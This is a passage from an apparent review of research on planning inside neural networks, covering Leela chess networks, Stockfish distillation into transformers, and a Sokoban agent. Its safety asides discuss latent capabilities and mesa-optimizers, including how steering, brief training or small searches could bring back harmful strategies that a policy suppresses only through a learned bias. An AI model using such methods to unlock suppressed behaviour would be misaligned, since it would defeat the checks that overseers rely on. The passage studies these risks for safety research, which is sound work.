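These tests show that look-ahead operates in most of the forgotten puzzles, but not that it caused the correct move to rank first. To estimate how often it did, Sandmann and colleagues took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut all of the head's other connections instead. Also cutting a similar connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 percent.

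These figures are lower bounds, because the information can also travel by other routes. Even so, in many forgotten puzzles the early layers may have favoured the right move without calculating it, because they favour captures and checks, and most of the solutions are captures or checks. The queen capture in the example was already the top choice after a single layer.

The override happens late. In 63.4 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first just before the final layer's last step, which processes each square separately.

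### A preference for cautious chess

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers had learned a general preference for cautious moves. They call such preferences "safety priors", where "safety" refers to the safety of the player's own king and pieces, not to AI safety.

To measure caution, they used the handwritten scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a 2016 version of a conventional chess engine. The rules give separate scores for features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For a feature $c$ and a layer $\ell$, they calculated

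$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\left[\,c(s_m) - c(s)\,\right]$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that the reading from layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. If a layer gives 70 percent to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30 percent to one that reduces it by 10, the average change in king safety for that layer is +11 points. In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The late layers shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

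This is only a correlation, so they also steered the network. Using 10,000 ordinary positions, they found the direction in the activations that most strengthened the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. They pushed the activations the opposite way at layer 13, just before the override, using the same 768-number vector for every square and every puzzle.

It recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the feature, layer or strength. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129, which raised the solve rate from 88.6 to about 92.4 percent. Pushes in random directions had far less effect.

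The result is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but steering also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set whose solution no layer had found, so it did more than prevent the override. Since most solutions are forcing moves, any push towards forcing moves might help. Sandmann and colleagues tested this and found that a feature's association with captures, checks and sacrifices explained only part of its effect. Features concerning threats and the opponent's king worked better than that association would predict.

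In a second experiment, steering at layer 2 instead changed the correct move's probability little through the middle layers. About three quarters of the move's gain in log-odds appeared in the final layer, which suggests that the early steering worked mainly by weakening the late override.

### What the search would have chosen

Leela's policy learned to match the results of a search, so if the search had also preferred the cautious move, the network would only have been copying the search's mistake. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, with the settings that had produced the network's training data, and recorded the training target it would have generated.

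The search put an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. The network's final output gave it a median probability of 15.9 percent. The training objective did not cause this gap between the network and the search it imitates, because it would have rewarded the correct move if these positions had come up in training, which they most likely never did.

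A plausible explanation is that caution helps in most training positions, and the network also applies it in rare positions where it is a mistake. The cross-entropy between the network's probabilities and the search's target is consistent with this. The final layer reduces the average cross-entropy from 1.03 to 0.52 on solved puzzles but increases it from 1.72 to 2.22 on forgotten ones.

The engine usually recovers the move when it searches. The search needs to try the queen capture only once to find that the value output then gives Black a 99.8 percent chance of winning. Sandmann and colleagues measured how many nodes, or positions in the search tree, the engine needs to recover the move, and compared the normal network with a version whose policy came from layer 13. With one node, the engine plays the policy's first choice.

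| Search budget in nodes | Forgotten puzzles solved, normal policy | Forgotten puzzles solved, policy from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

A search of only eight nodes corrects more than half of the errors. The last layer makes these puzzles harder to solve by search, but it helps on solved puzzles when there is little or no search. Without that layer, the policy finds only 76.7 percent of the correct moves on solved puzzles at one node, though it almost catches up by eight nodes.

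The search can fail too. In 49 forgotten puzzles, it did not produce the solution as a training target, mostly because the value output wrongly rated the position after the correct move as losing.

These results matter for the question of inheritance because they show that the network can represent the line the planner would have found and still not choose the planner's move. An inspector who read the mating line from Leela's activations would have predicted the wrong move. Similarly, a probe might show that the delivery robot's network represents the route through the seedlings, even though the robot always takes the path. Evidence of a plan inside a network is therefore not enough to predict the network's behaviour.

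Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran the causal tests on only one. They point to similar effects in language models, where researchers can read the correct answer from a middle layer but the model then gives a wrong one, either because the prompt contains a false example or because the model tends to agree with the user.

### Training a network to play without search

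Leela's developers trained the policy to guide a search, but people also use it to play without one. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, published in August 2026, Szymon Miłosz, Piotr Duch and Szymon Grabowski argue that imitating a search is a poor proxy for playing well without it. They identify two mismatches.

The first concerns the training target, the search's visit counts. These show how often the search explored each move, which is only a rough guide to the move most likely to win when the player cannot calculate further. A search might favour a sharp line because it can work out every later move, while a network playing without search may do better with a simpler one.

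The other mismatch is between the positions the network trained on and those it reaches when playing without search. The training games came from players that used search, so the network's own mistakes can lead it to unfamiliar positions, where it is more likely to make further mistakes.

Miłosz and colleagues cite the forgotten puzzles as an example of the mismatch in targets. The later experiment with the training search does not support this, because the search would have given the right target in almost all of those positions. Their more general argument does not depend on the example.

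To correct both mismatches, they took BT4, the larger Leela network that Lin and colleagues had traced, and trained it further on games against itself without any search. At each position, the program draws a move from the policy and compares the value output before and after it:

$$A(s,a) = \left(1 - v(s')\right) - v(s)$$

$v$ is the expected score for the player to move, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½. The opponent is to move in $s'$, so the formula subtracts $v(s')$ from 1 to get the player's expected score. If $v$ is 0.50 before a sacrifice and 0.05 after it, then $A$ is 0.45, and training makes the sacrifice more likely. The policy thus learns to use the value output's estimate from one move later.

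The method can only reinforce moves that the program tries. If the policy settles on one favourite too early, it never discovers that its second choice was better. Miłosz and colleagues therefore added a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network considered promising. Leaving out a separate term that trains the value output, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[A(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left[\,\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,\pi\,\right]\right]$$

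where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original policy and $\beta$, usually 0.01, is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the original policy gave a move 30 percent and the new one gives it 0.3 percent. That move adds $0.3 \ln 100$, or about 1.4, to the divergence. A move that falls from 0.1 percent to 0.001 percent adds only 0.005. The penalty thus protects plausible alternatives and largely ignores bad moves.

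In the main version, the program also chose moves more randomly while the result was uncertain, and almost deterministically once the value output predicted the result with high confidence. The extra training used 2,000 steps and about two million positions, very little compared with the network's original training.

### Better at puzzles, hardly stronger at chess

Accuracy on 100,000 Lichess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent. It rose more on difficult problems, from 60.0 to 62.7 percent on puzzles rated 2400 or higher and from 77 to 81 percent on mates in four.

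Playing strength without search barely changed. The main version gained 11.7 ± 8.3 Elo points over the original network, and a version without the varying randomness gained 16.6 ± 8.3. Miłosz and colleagues warn that the larger figure is probably exaggerated because it is the best of many configurations, and that they trained each configuration only once. Training with the varying randomness but no penalty gained 9.8 points, so it is unclear how much the penalty itself added.

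They also trained the original network directly on puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps and with the test puzzles removed from the training data. This control scored 96.8 percent on the 100,000 puzzles, by far the best result in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original network, it won 169, drew 101 and lost 730.

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to training on a fixed set of outside positions rather than on positions from the network's own games. A puzzle always contains a winning move, but most positions in a game do not, so a network that has learned to expect one may attack when it should defend. If so, the caution that makes Leela fail the forgotten puzzles is useful in ordinary play. Sandmann and colleagues chose their steering for its effect on puzzles, so this result is also a reason not to assume that the steering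 would make Leela a stronger player.

### Which abilities come back

The extra self-play recovered moves that the original network had nearly chosen. The original network chose the wrong move in 6,840 puzzle positions, and in 71 percent of these the correct move was its second choice. The main version corrected 1,595 of them. Its success depended heavily on how much probability the original network had given the correct move.

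| Original probability of the correct move | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | None of 390 |
| 5–15% | About 4% |
| 15–30% | 21–22% |
| Above 30% | About 41% |

In one recovered puzzle, the original policy ranked a queen sacrifice third, although the value output rated the position after the sacrifice as a certain win. Sampling the sacrifice during training would therefore produce a strong signal in its favour. The main version solved 1,405 puzzles that the original network had failed, but failed 383 that the original had solved.

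A network can therefore be capable of more than its usual choices show. Adding a fixed vector to the activations, brief further training or a search of eight nodes can each produce moves that the policy alone does not play. All three methods are simple to apply, though the steering vector was not small, at about half the typical size of the activations.

In chess, the hidden moves are good ones. But if a planner had found harmful strategies and its distilled policy avoided them only because of a learned bias, similar changes might bring those strategies back. Tests of the policy's first choices would not reveal this risk. Checking its second and third choices, or running it with a small search, would give some warning.

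## Stockfish copied into a transformer

Leela's network and its search improve each other, so it is hard to tell which of the network's habits came from the planner. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang et al., 2024) removed this feedback loop. The teacher was Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, and the student was a transformer that never guided the teacher's search.

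Stockfish also searches differently from Leela. It uses alpha-beta search, which works through moves and replies systematically and skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. A small, fast neural network evaluates the position at the end of each line of play.

### Fifteen billion labelled moves

Ruoss and colleagues extracted about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on Lichess. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion move values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They published the results as the ChessBench dataset.

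Stockfish gives its evaluations in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula converts an advantage of $c$ centipawns into a winning percentage:

$$w = \frac{100}{1 + \exp(-0.00368208\,c)}$$

An advantage of one pawn converts to a 59 percent chance of winning, and an advantage of three pawns to 75 percent. For a forced mate, Stockfish reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score in pawns. Ruoss and colleagues recorded every forced mate as 100 percent, regardless of its length.

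Stockfish had calculated the length of each mate, but the researchers recorded its answers in a way that did not distinguish quick mates from slow ones, so the student's training did not favor quick mates. In one game, a small version of the network could have forced mate in three but started a mate in five. Because the student sees only the current board, it might switch to another winning plan on the next move, and it sometimes drew or even lost games it should have won. On Lichess, the researchers worked around the problem by letting Stockfish choose among the student's top five moves when both programs gave all five a winning chance above 99 percent, so the student's results there include a little help from search.

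### What the student learns to predict

Ruoss and colleagues compared three training targets. The first is the value of a move. The network receives a board $s$ and a legal move $a$, and divides its probability among 128 equal ranges of winning percentage. The program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value:

$$\hat a(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{128} z_i\, P_\theta(z_i \mid s, a)$$

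Here $z_i$ is the winning percentage that stands for range $i$, and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the network with weights $\theta$ gives to that range.

The second target is the value of a position. To choose a move, the program uses the rules to generate each possible next position, then picks the one with the lowest predicted value for the opponent. This is effectively a search one move deep. The third target is Stockfish's best move. Training on it is behaviour cloning, and choosing a move then takes only one forward pass.

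They tested the targets on networks with 9 million weights. The table gives puzzle accuracy after training on 1 million games, and Elo ratings relative to the network that learned best moves.

| Training target | Puzzles solved | Relative Elo, same games | Relative Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| Value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
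| Best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Each position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games supply about 30 times as many move values as position values. With equal numbers of examples, the two value targets perform about equally well. Behaviour cloning remains about 250 points behind, probably because its target doesn't show how much better the best move is than the others. Anthony and colleagues had found a similar but smaller effect in Hex, where visit shares were a better target than the chosen move. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on probabilities for all moves would close most of the gap in chess.

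The main models predict move values, and the largest has 270 million weights. It does not search a tree, but it compares about 30 possible moves before choosing one, so it is not a policy in the narrow sense of a model that chooses in a single forward pass.

### The student against its teacher

In a tournament with 400 games between each pair of programs, the student finished well below its teacher. The table also gives accuracy on 10,000 Lichess puzzles, where a program must find every move of the solution.

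| Program | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million weights | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million weights | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million weights | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
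| Leela, value only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

The 412-point gap means that the student would score about 9 percent against its teacher. Search adds 693 points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. The student also did not save much time compared with an efficient search. It averaged 57 milliseconds per position, while Leela took 116 milliseconds for 400 simulations and was 559 points stronger.

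Puzzle scores overstate how close the student is to the planners in playing strength. It solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search but is 171 Elo points weaker in games. Leela's policy solves fewer puzzles than the student but plays games equally well.

Ruoss and colleagues warn that they can draw some conclusions only by comparing their own models with each other. The other engines receive the history of the game, while the distilled transformer receives little more than the current board. AlphaZero and Leela learned by reinforcement learning, and AlphaZero trained on 44 million games with a network about a tenth the size of the transformer. Leela's developers also aimed to build the strongest possible engine, whereas Ruoss and colleagues wanted to learn how well a transformer could approximate a search.

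They describe Leela's network as convolutional, an older design. But they took it from the project's download page, *Best Networks*, and the T82 network on that page matches the one that *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* identifies as the 15-layer transformer Jenner and colleagues studied. The Leela rows therefore probably describe the network in which researchers found learned look-ahead.

### Why 2895 is on a different scale

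The same student reached a blitz rating of 2895 on Lichess in 174 games against humans. Ratings depend on the group of opponents, so this does not mean the student is stronger than its teacher. In 228 games there, mostly against other programs, its rating was 2299, which Ruoss and colleagues used to set the scale of their tournament.

They suggest three reasons for the difference of almost 600 points. Humans tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and benefit when the student struggles to finish games. Humans and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. Programs may also punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

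Ruoss and colleagues call the student's play against humans "grandmaster level". *Beyond Search-Imitation* avoids that label for such networks because online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested the networks in long games. The only games on record against a human outside Lichess come from a test by Lin and colleagues, in which the newer Leela network BT4 won all five games against a player rated above 2100.

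Experienced chess players who reviewed the student's games traced most of its losses against programs to one tactical blunder per game. They also found its style unlike Stockfish's, with more sacrifices and more moves that set the opponent difficult problems. In one game, the student gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better. Stockfish's evaluation differed, and the reviewers thought Stockfish was right. One move later, the student's evaluation matched Stockfish's. So a network can closely match a search's values on average and still be wrong in positions where the search has found a specific refutation.

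### Memorization and the remaining gap

Only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Even if the student had solved all of those from memory, it would still have solved at least 95.3 percent of the others. In ordinary test games the overlap was 14.7 percent, but it consisted mostly of early positions. The training set contains about 57 move values for every weight in the largest network, far too many for the network to store individually.

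Memorizing positions therefore cannot explain the result, but a network can generalize to new boards without searching. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm can be distilled into a transformer. Their measurements show that the transformer approximates the algorithm's output. They did not examine its activations, so it is unclear whether it calculates continuations or relies on very good pattern recognition.

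In experiments with smaller networks, giving Stockfish ten times as long to evaluate each move did not improve the student's puzzle score, which suggests that the teacher's accuracy was not the main limit. More layers could in principle let a network carry out more steps of a search. With the number of weights held constant, puzzle accuracy was 79.5 percent with 8 layers, 81.3 percent with 16 and 79.5 percent with 32. Accuracy did not improve beyond 16 layers, so there is no sign of an inner search that deepens as layers are added, although very deep networks can also be harder to train.

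Larger transformers play better, but going from 136 to 270 million weights added only 40 Elo points. At that rate, the transformer would need about ten more doublings to match Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether scale alone would close the gap, and suggest that a better architecture or better training may be necessary.

They also see a safety advantage in one-way distillation. The method needs a strong teacher to begin with, and the student is unlikely to become much stronger than that teacher, so there is little risk of large unknown abilities appearing suddenly. Expert iteration lacks this limit because each student helps create a stronger teacher. The limit applies only to overall strength, so a student could still learn any harmful strategy that its teacher already uses.

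### Searchless chess by 2026

Better architectures have since made searchless networks stronger. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reached 2347 on the same scale with one forward pass per move, and 2385 by comparing the values of all legal moves. In May 2026, *Chessformer* raised these figures to 2374 and 2466. Its policy uses about 1/56 as much computation per move as Ruoss and colleagues' student.

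BT4, the network in *Chessformer*, is also a case of one-way distillation, since it learned from a fixed set of games that an earlier Leela network played using a search of 600 nodes per move. It is strong partly because one component adjusts attention between squares to suit the position, so that a rook's square can easily exchange information with squares a rook's move away. In small networks, this component added 83 Elo points over a standard way of encoding position. The training data and teacher also differ from those of Ruoss and colleagues, so architecture may not explain the whole improvement.

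Choosing a move by comparing the values of all legal moves still produces stronger play than taking the policy's top move. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the usual advantage on puzzles at about 150 Elo points. Further self-play training has barely improved how well the Lc0 network BT4 plays without search.

Long combinations are still difficult for BT4, which solved only 58.0 percent of mates in five when *Beyond Search-Imitation* required a correct move at every step. Search therefore still adds a lot of strength. The small network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* is rated 1,658 by itself and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. With search, Leela versions that use the *Chessformer* design have beaten Stockfish in several computer tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes April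 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela from an engine rating list, but these are on yet another scale.

### Legal moves in strange positions

Millidge expected an amortized agent's behaviour to stay close to its training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested how a distilled chess network behaves off-distribution. They trained a 270-million-weight network on ChessBench to predict Stockfish's best move, after removing every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or two bishops on same-coloured squares. Such positions arise only after a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece.

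The network could output any of 1,968 moves, and the program did not filter out illegal ones. Mészáros and colleagues also tested the network on the 959 unfamiliar starting positions of Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns, and on artificial boards with up to four white rooks and 15 white knights.

| Positions | Legal moves | Agreement with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
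| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Puzzles of the kinds removed from training | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards crowded with rooks and knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network made only four illegal moves in 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles. All four moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to protect its king. So the network learned how pieces move well enough to play almost always legally far outside its training data.

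Move quality is harder to judge. On puzzles, which have one clearly best move, the network did almost as well in unfamiliar positions as in ordinary ones. In a starting position, many moves are reasonable, so a move that differs from Stockfish's isn't necessarily a mistake.

In 72 percent of the Chess960 starting positions, the network opened by moving the d-pawn or c-pawn two squares, both standard openings in ordinary chess. Stockfish chose these moves in only 28 percent of the positions and varied its openings much more with the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to have kept a habit from ordinary chess after the original reason for it has gone.

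### Chess960 and Horde

Mészáros and colleagues then played the network against five weakened versions of Stockfish, numbered 0 to 4. In standard chess, it scored 61 percent and finished third of the six players. In Chess960, it scored 36 percent and finished fifth, although a full-strength Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides. The network's Elo rating relative to each version of Stockfish was 224 to 253 points lower in Chess960 than in standard chess. Ruoss and colleagues had found a larger drop in the Lichess rating of their 9-million-weight student, from 2054 in standard chess to 1539 in Chess960.

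In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. The network made legal moves 96 percent of the time but finished last, winning 15 percent of its games. The paper's results table implies that it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 45 of its 250 as Black. The text gives 76 wins as Black, but that seems to be the total for both colors.

The network did better as Black, which Mészáros and colleagues see as a sign that it learned that capturing pieces is good, even with a new objective. But Black also won about 61 percent of the games between the search programs, so the side the network played may explain the difference. Capturing pawns is useful in ordinary chess too, so the network's wins don't show that it adopted the new objective.

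On Lichess, the gap between standard chess and Chess960 disappeared. The network was rated 1550 ± 45 in standard chess and 1571 ± 51 in Chess960, compared with 1178 ± 68 in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that humans also lose strength in Chess960 because they depend on familiar patterns and memorized openings, while Stockfish searches as usual.

This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Only 14 percent of the standard games were against humans, compared with 57 percent of the Chess960 games, and the average opponent was much stronger in Chess960. The two variants also have different groups of players, so equal ratings may not mean equal skill. The network beat 48.5 percent of players in standard chess and 42.9 percent in Chess960.

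### How far the planner adapts

The Chess960 results support a moderate version of Millidge's claim. The network's ability to pick legal moves extends well beyond its training data, but its strategy weakens more than a planner's when the starting position changes. The network is also much weaker than the best searchless networks, partly because it was trained only on best moves, so a stronger one might lose less strength under the same change.

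Horde is a less fair test because the network's input doesn't describe the new objective, so the network has to respond to a board full of pawns as though the game were ordinary chess. The planner had more help, because Mészáros and colleagues used Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish whose programmers had already built in the rules of many variants. They used it because ordinary Stockfish searches for checkmate and so cannot play Horde.

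A planner can adapt to a new starting position without changes to its code, but not to new rules or a new aim. Stockfish also works with exact rules, whereas MuZero has to learn its model. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) tested MuZero and found that planning could make up for small changes in the environment if the model was good enough, but that planning alone did not produce strong performance in unfamiliar environments.

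## A Sokoban agent that plans without having a planner to copy

Leela's network learned to look ahead while learning to imitate a search. The imitation may have caused this, or networks may learn to look ahead whenever a task rewards it. One way to find out is to look for planning in an agent that never had a planner to copy, such as one that researchers have studied in the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level impossible to finish. The levels in these studies usually have four boxes and four targets on an 8-by-8 floor. The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses a point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. These rewards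 can encourage mistakes, because the agent earns a point for pushing a box onto a target even if that box then blocks the way to the others.

### The DRC agent

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC, short for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It is recurrent, which means that it carries a memory from one step to the next. In the version that most later work examines, the memory changes as follows:

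$$s_t = f_\theta(f_\theta(f_\theta(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the memory after step $t$, $i_t$ is the network's encoding of the current board, and $f_\theta$ is one tick, meaning one pass through three layers. The network runs three ticks per step, so it applies nine layers in sequence for each move. The memory has the same layout as the board, and each layer updates each square mainly from the 3-by-3 block around it.

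The training was model-free. Each update to the weights pointed in the direction

$$(g_t - v_\theta(h_t))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed so far, $g_t$ is the reward it went on to collect (partly estimated), and $v_\theta(h_t)$ is the reward the network had predicted. If the network predicted 6 points and the agent collected 9, training made the chosen action more likely. The agent had no demonstrations, no search and no explicit model of the game, and nothing in its training required it to predict the next board.

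After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99 percent of ordinary test levels, compared with 96 percent for the best network without a memory. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent. Search still helped on the hardest levels. A DRC with more layers solved 80 percent of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a smaller DRC solved 94 percent in 10 hours.

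A tree search can also use extra time before it acts. To test whether DRC can too, Guez and colleagues made the agent stand still at the start of a level while the network kept processing the same board. Up to ten of these "thinking steps" raised the success rate on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the agent, with 1.29 million weights, and measured a gain of 4.7 percent from six thinking steps. Beyond 16 steps, the success rate fell slightly.

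The fixed computation per move, which Millidge's safety argument partly relied on, therefore limits a policy with a memory less. Its owner can improve its choices by giving it more time, though the improvement is small and soon stops.

### Reading and changing the plan

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone, whereas Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for the plan inside the network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They required evidence that the agent forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

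They guessed that the network might store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either value can also be "never". They trained simple probes to read these facts from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for a square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. When drawn on the board as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

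The routes developed over time. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, a longer route had replaced that one. In other levels, the agent first planned to push two boxes to the same target, then changed the plan for one of them. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and several could grow in the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to a parallel search from both ends, whereas Monte Carlo tree search works only forwards.

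They also designed levels with a tempting mistake. One box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent solved at least half of the levels with 2-square corridors without extra thinking time, but it needed three thinking steps to solve at least half of those with 14-square corridors. The delay alone does not prove that the agent searches, because any computation that passes information from square to square would take longer in a longer corridor. But the probes showed the planned route growing back from the far end, and the agent's plan for the first box changed when the route reached the entrance.

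To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They chose levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. This made the agent take the long route in 90 to 99 percent of the levels, depending on the layer. The equivalent change for boxes made it push a box along the longer route in 56 to 81 percent. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in at most 34 percent. This is stronger causal evidence than the Leela probe has provided.

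Bush and colleagues also changed the walls during play, which resembles the altered-garden test for the delivery robot. When a new wall blocked the planned route, the agent found a way around it in all five examples they show. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent switched to it in three of five examples. They suspect the network treats some routes as finished and stops looking for better ones. The agent therefore often meets the test for consequentialist behaviour, but less reliably than a planner that runs a new search at every step.

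### Pacing before acting

The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such loops on medium-difficulty levels, mostly starting within the first five steps. They proposed that training had reinforced the loops because looping gives the network time to improve its plan before it makes an irreversible push.

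Several experiments support this explanation. Six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75 percent of the early loops. When the researchers replaced a loop with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed the same path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. They also trained agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller that penalty was, the more often the agents stood still instead of walking in circles, while the total time spent in loops stayed roughly constant. The plan also improved about 60 percent faster during loops than at similar times in other levels.

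The agent can thus get more computation through its own actions, so a limit on computation per move does not limit how much it uses before an important decision. Some loops may still be accidental. A probe for whether the agent was currently in a loop performed poorly, so there is little evidence that the network represents that it is pausing.

### From a box to its target

Probes can show that a plan exists without showing how the network builds it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of that process in the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). Each layer's memory contains 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 store parts of the plan. They call these path channels. For example, a high number for a square in a "box down" channel means that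 the agent will push a box down from that square.

Suppose a box is in row 1, column 1, and its target is in row 3, column 3, with open floor around them. The box can go down twice and then right twice, or right twice and then down twice. The network chooses a route in five overlapping stages.

1. **Start.** Weights that detect boxes and targets activate short pieces of path. Both the "down" and the "right" channel become active at the box, and pieces leading into the target appear beside it.
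2. **Extend.** Small grids of weights, called plan-extension kernels, copy these activations to neighbouring squares. Some extend a path forwards from the box and others extend it backwards from the target. Weaker kernels add turns, so the network prefers to continue in a straight line.
3. **Stop.** Walls and targets add negative numbers, which prevent a path from running through a wall or past the target.
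4. **Choose.** The two routes require different pushes from the box's first square. The "down" and "right" channels suppress each other there, so the one with the slightly higher number soon wins.
5. **Act.** Other channels work out where the agent has to walk. To push the box down, for example, it must first stand above the box. A final group of channels selects its next step.

When the researchers removed the connections through which "down" and "right" suppress each other, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network uses this suppression to choose between them.

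The same kernels also let the network abandon a dead end. In a larger level, a path growing backwards from the target ran into a wall. The negative number at the wall spread back along the path and weakened it, and another route replaced it. When the researchers made the number at the wall positive, the network kept the bad path and planned to push the box through the wall. They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels. Changing the number kept the network from dropping the path 85 percent of the time in channels for the distant future and 49 percent of the time in channels for the near future.

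Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent. The plan-extension kernels encode where a box will be after a push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game even though its designers gave it none.

### Looking for a separate goal

The 2025 study concludes that DRC is a mesa-optimizer, a term it takes from Hubinger and colleagues, because the activations in the path channels both describe possible routes and determine which one DRC chooses. The same group's 2024 study had tentatively concluded that DRC does not carry out an explicit search. The researchers had found no separate values for competing plans, and the thinking time DRC needed for a level did not match the work a standard search program needed.

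In the later study, Taufeeque and colleagues explain how the network compares routes, but the value they found is not a separate score that someone could replace. In one experiment, they placed two unfinished routes in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each needed two more squares to reach the target, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one still needed two, it chose the shorter route. A planner using the training reward would have chosen the shorter route both times, because each step reduces that reward.

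In ordinary play, the network usually prefers short routes because paths grow only a few squares per tick and short ones tend to connect first. This is a mild, real example of a learned preference that matches the training reward in familiar situations and differs from it elsewhere. The researchers describe the difference as benign.

The broader aim of getting boxes to targets is also built into the way the network plans. Bush and colleagues tested the network on levels with no agent, so nothing could push the boxes. It still planned routes from boxes to targets, although in some levels the plan later faded. This suggests the network connects boxes to targets whether or not doing so could earn a reward.

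DRC therefore has no separate scoring rule like the one in a tree search. The targets determine where paths begin and end, and the same weights determine how paths grow. The experiments changed the agent's route but did not give it a different aim. Putting a false target in the network's memory would change only where it represents the targets, and it would still try to push boxes onto them. So the studies show that model-free training can produce planning, but not that it produces a planner that could serve any goal.

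### How hard the plan is to read

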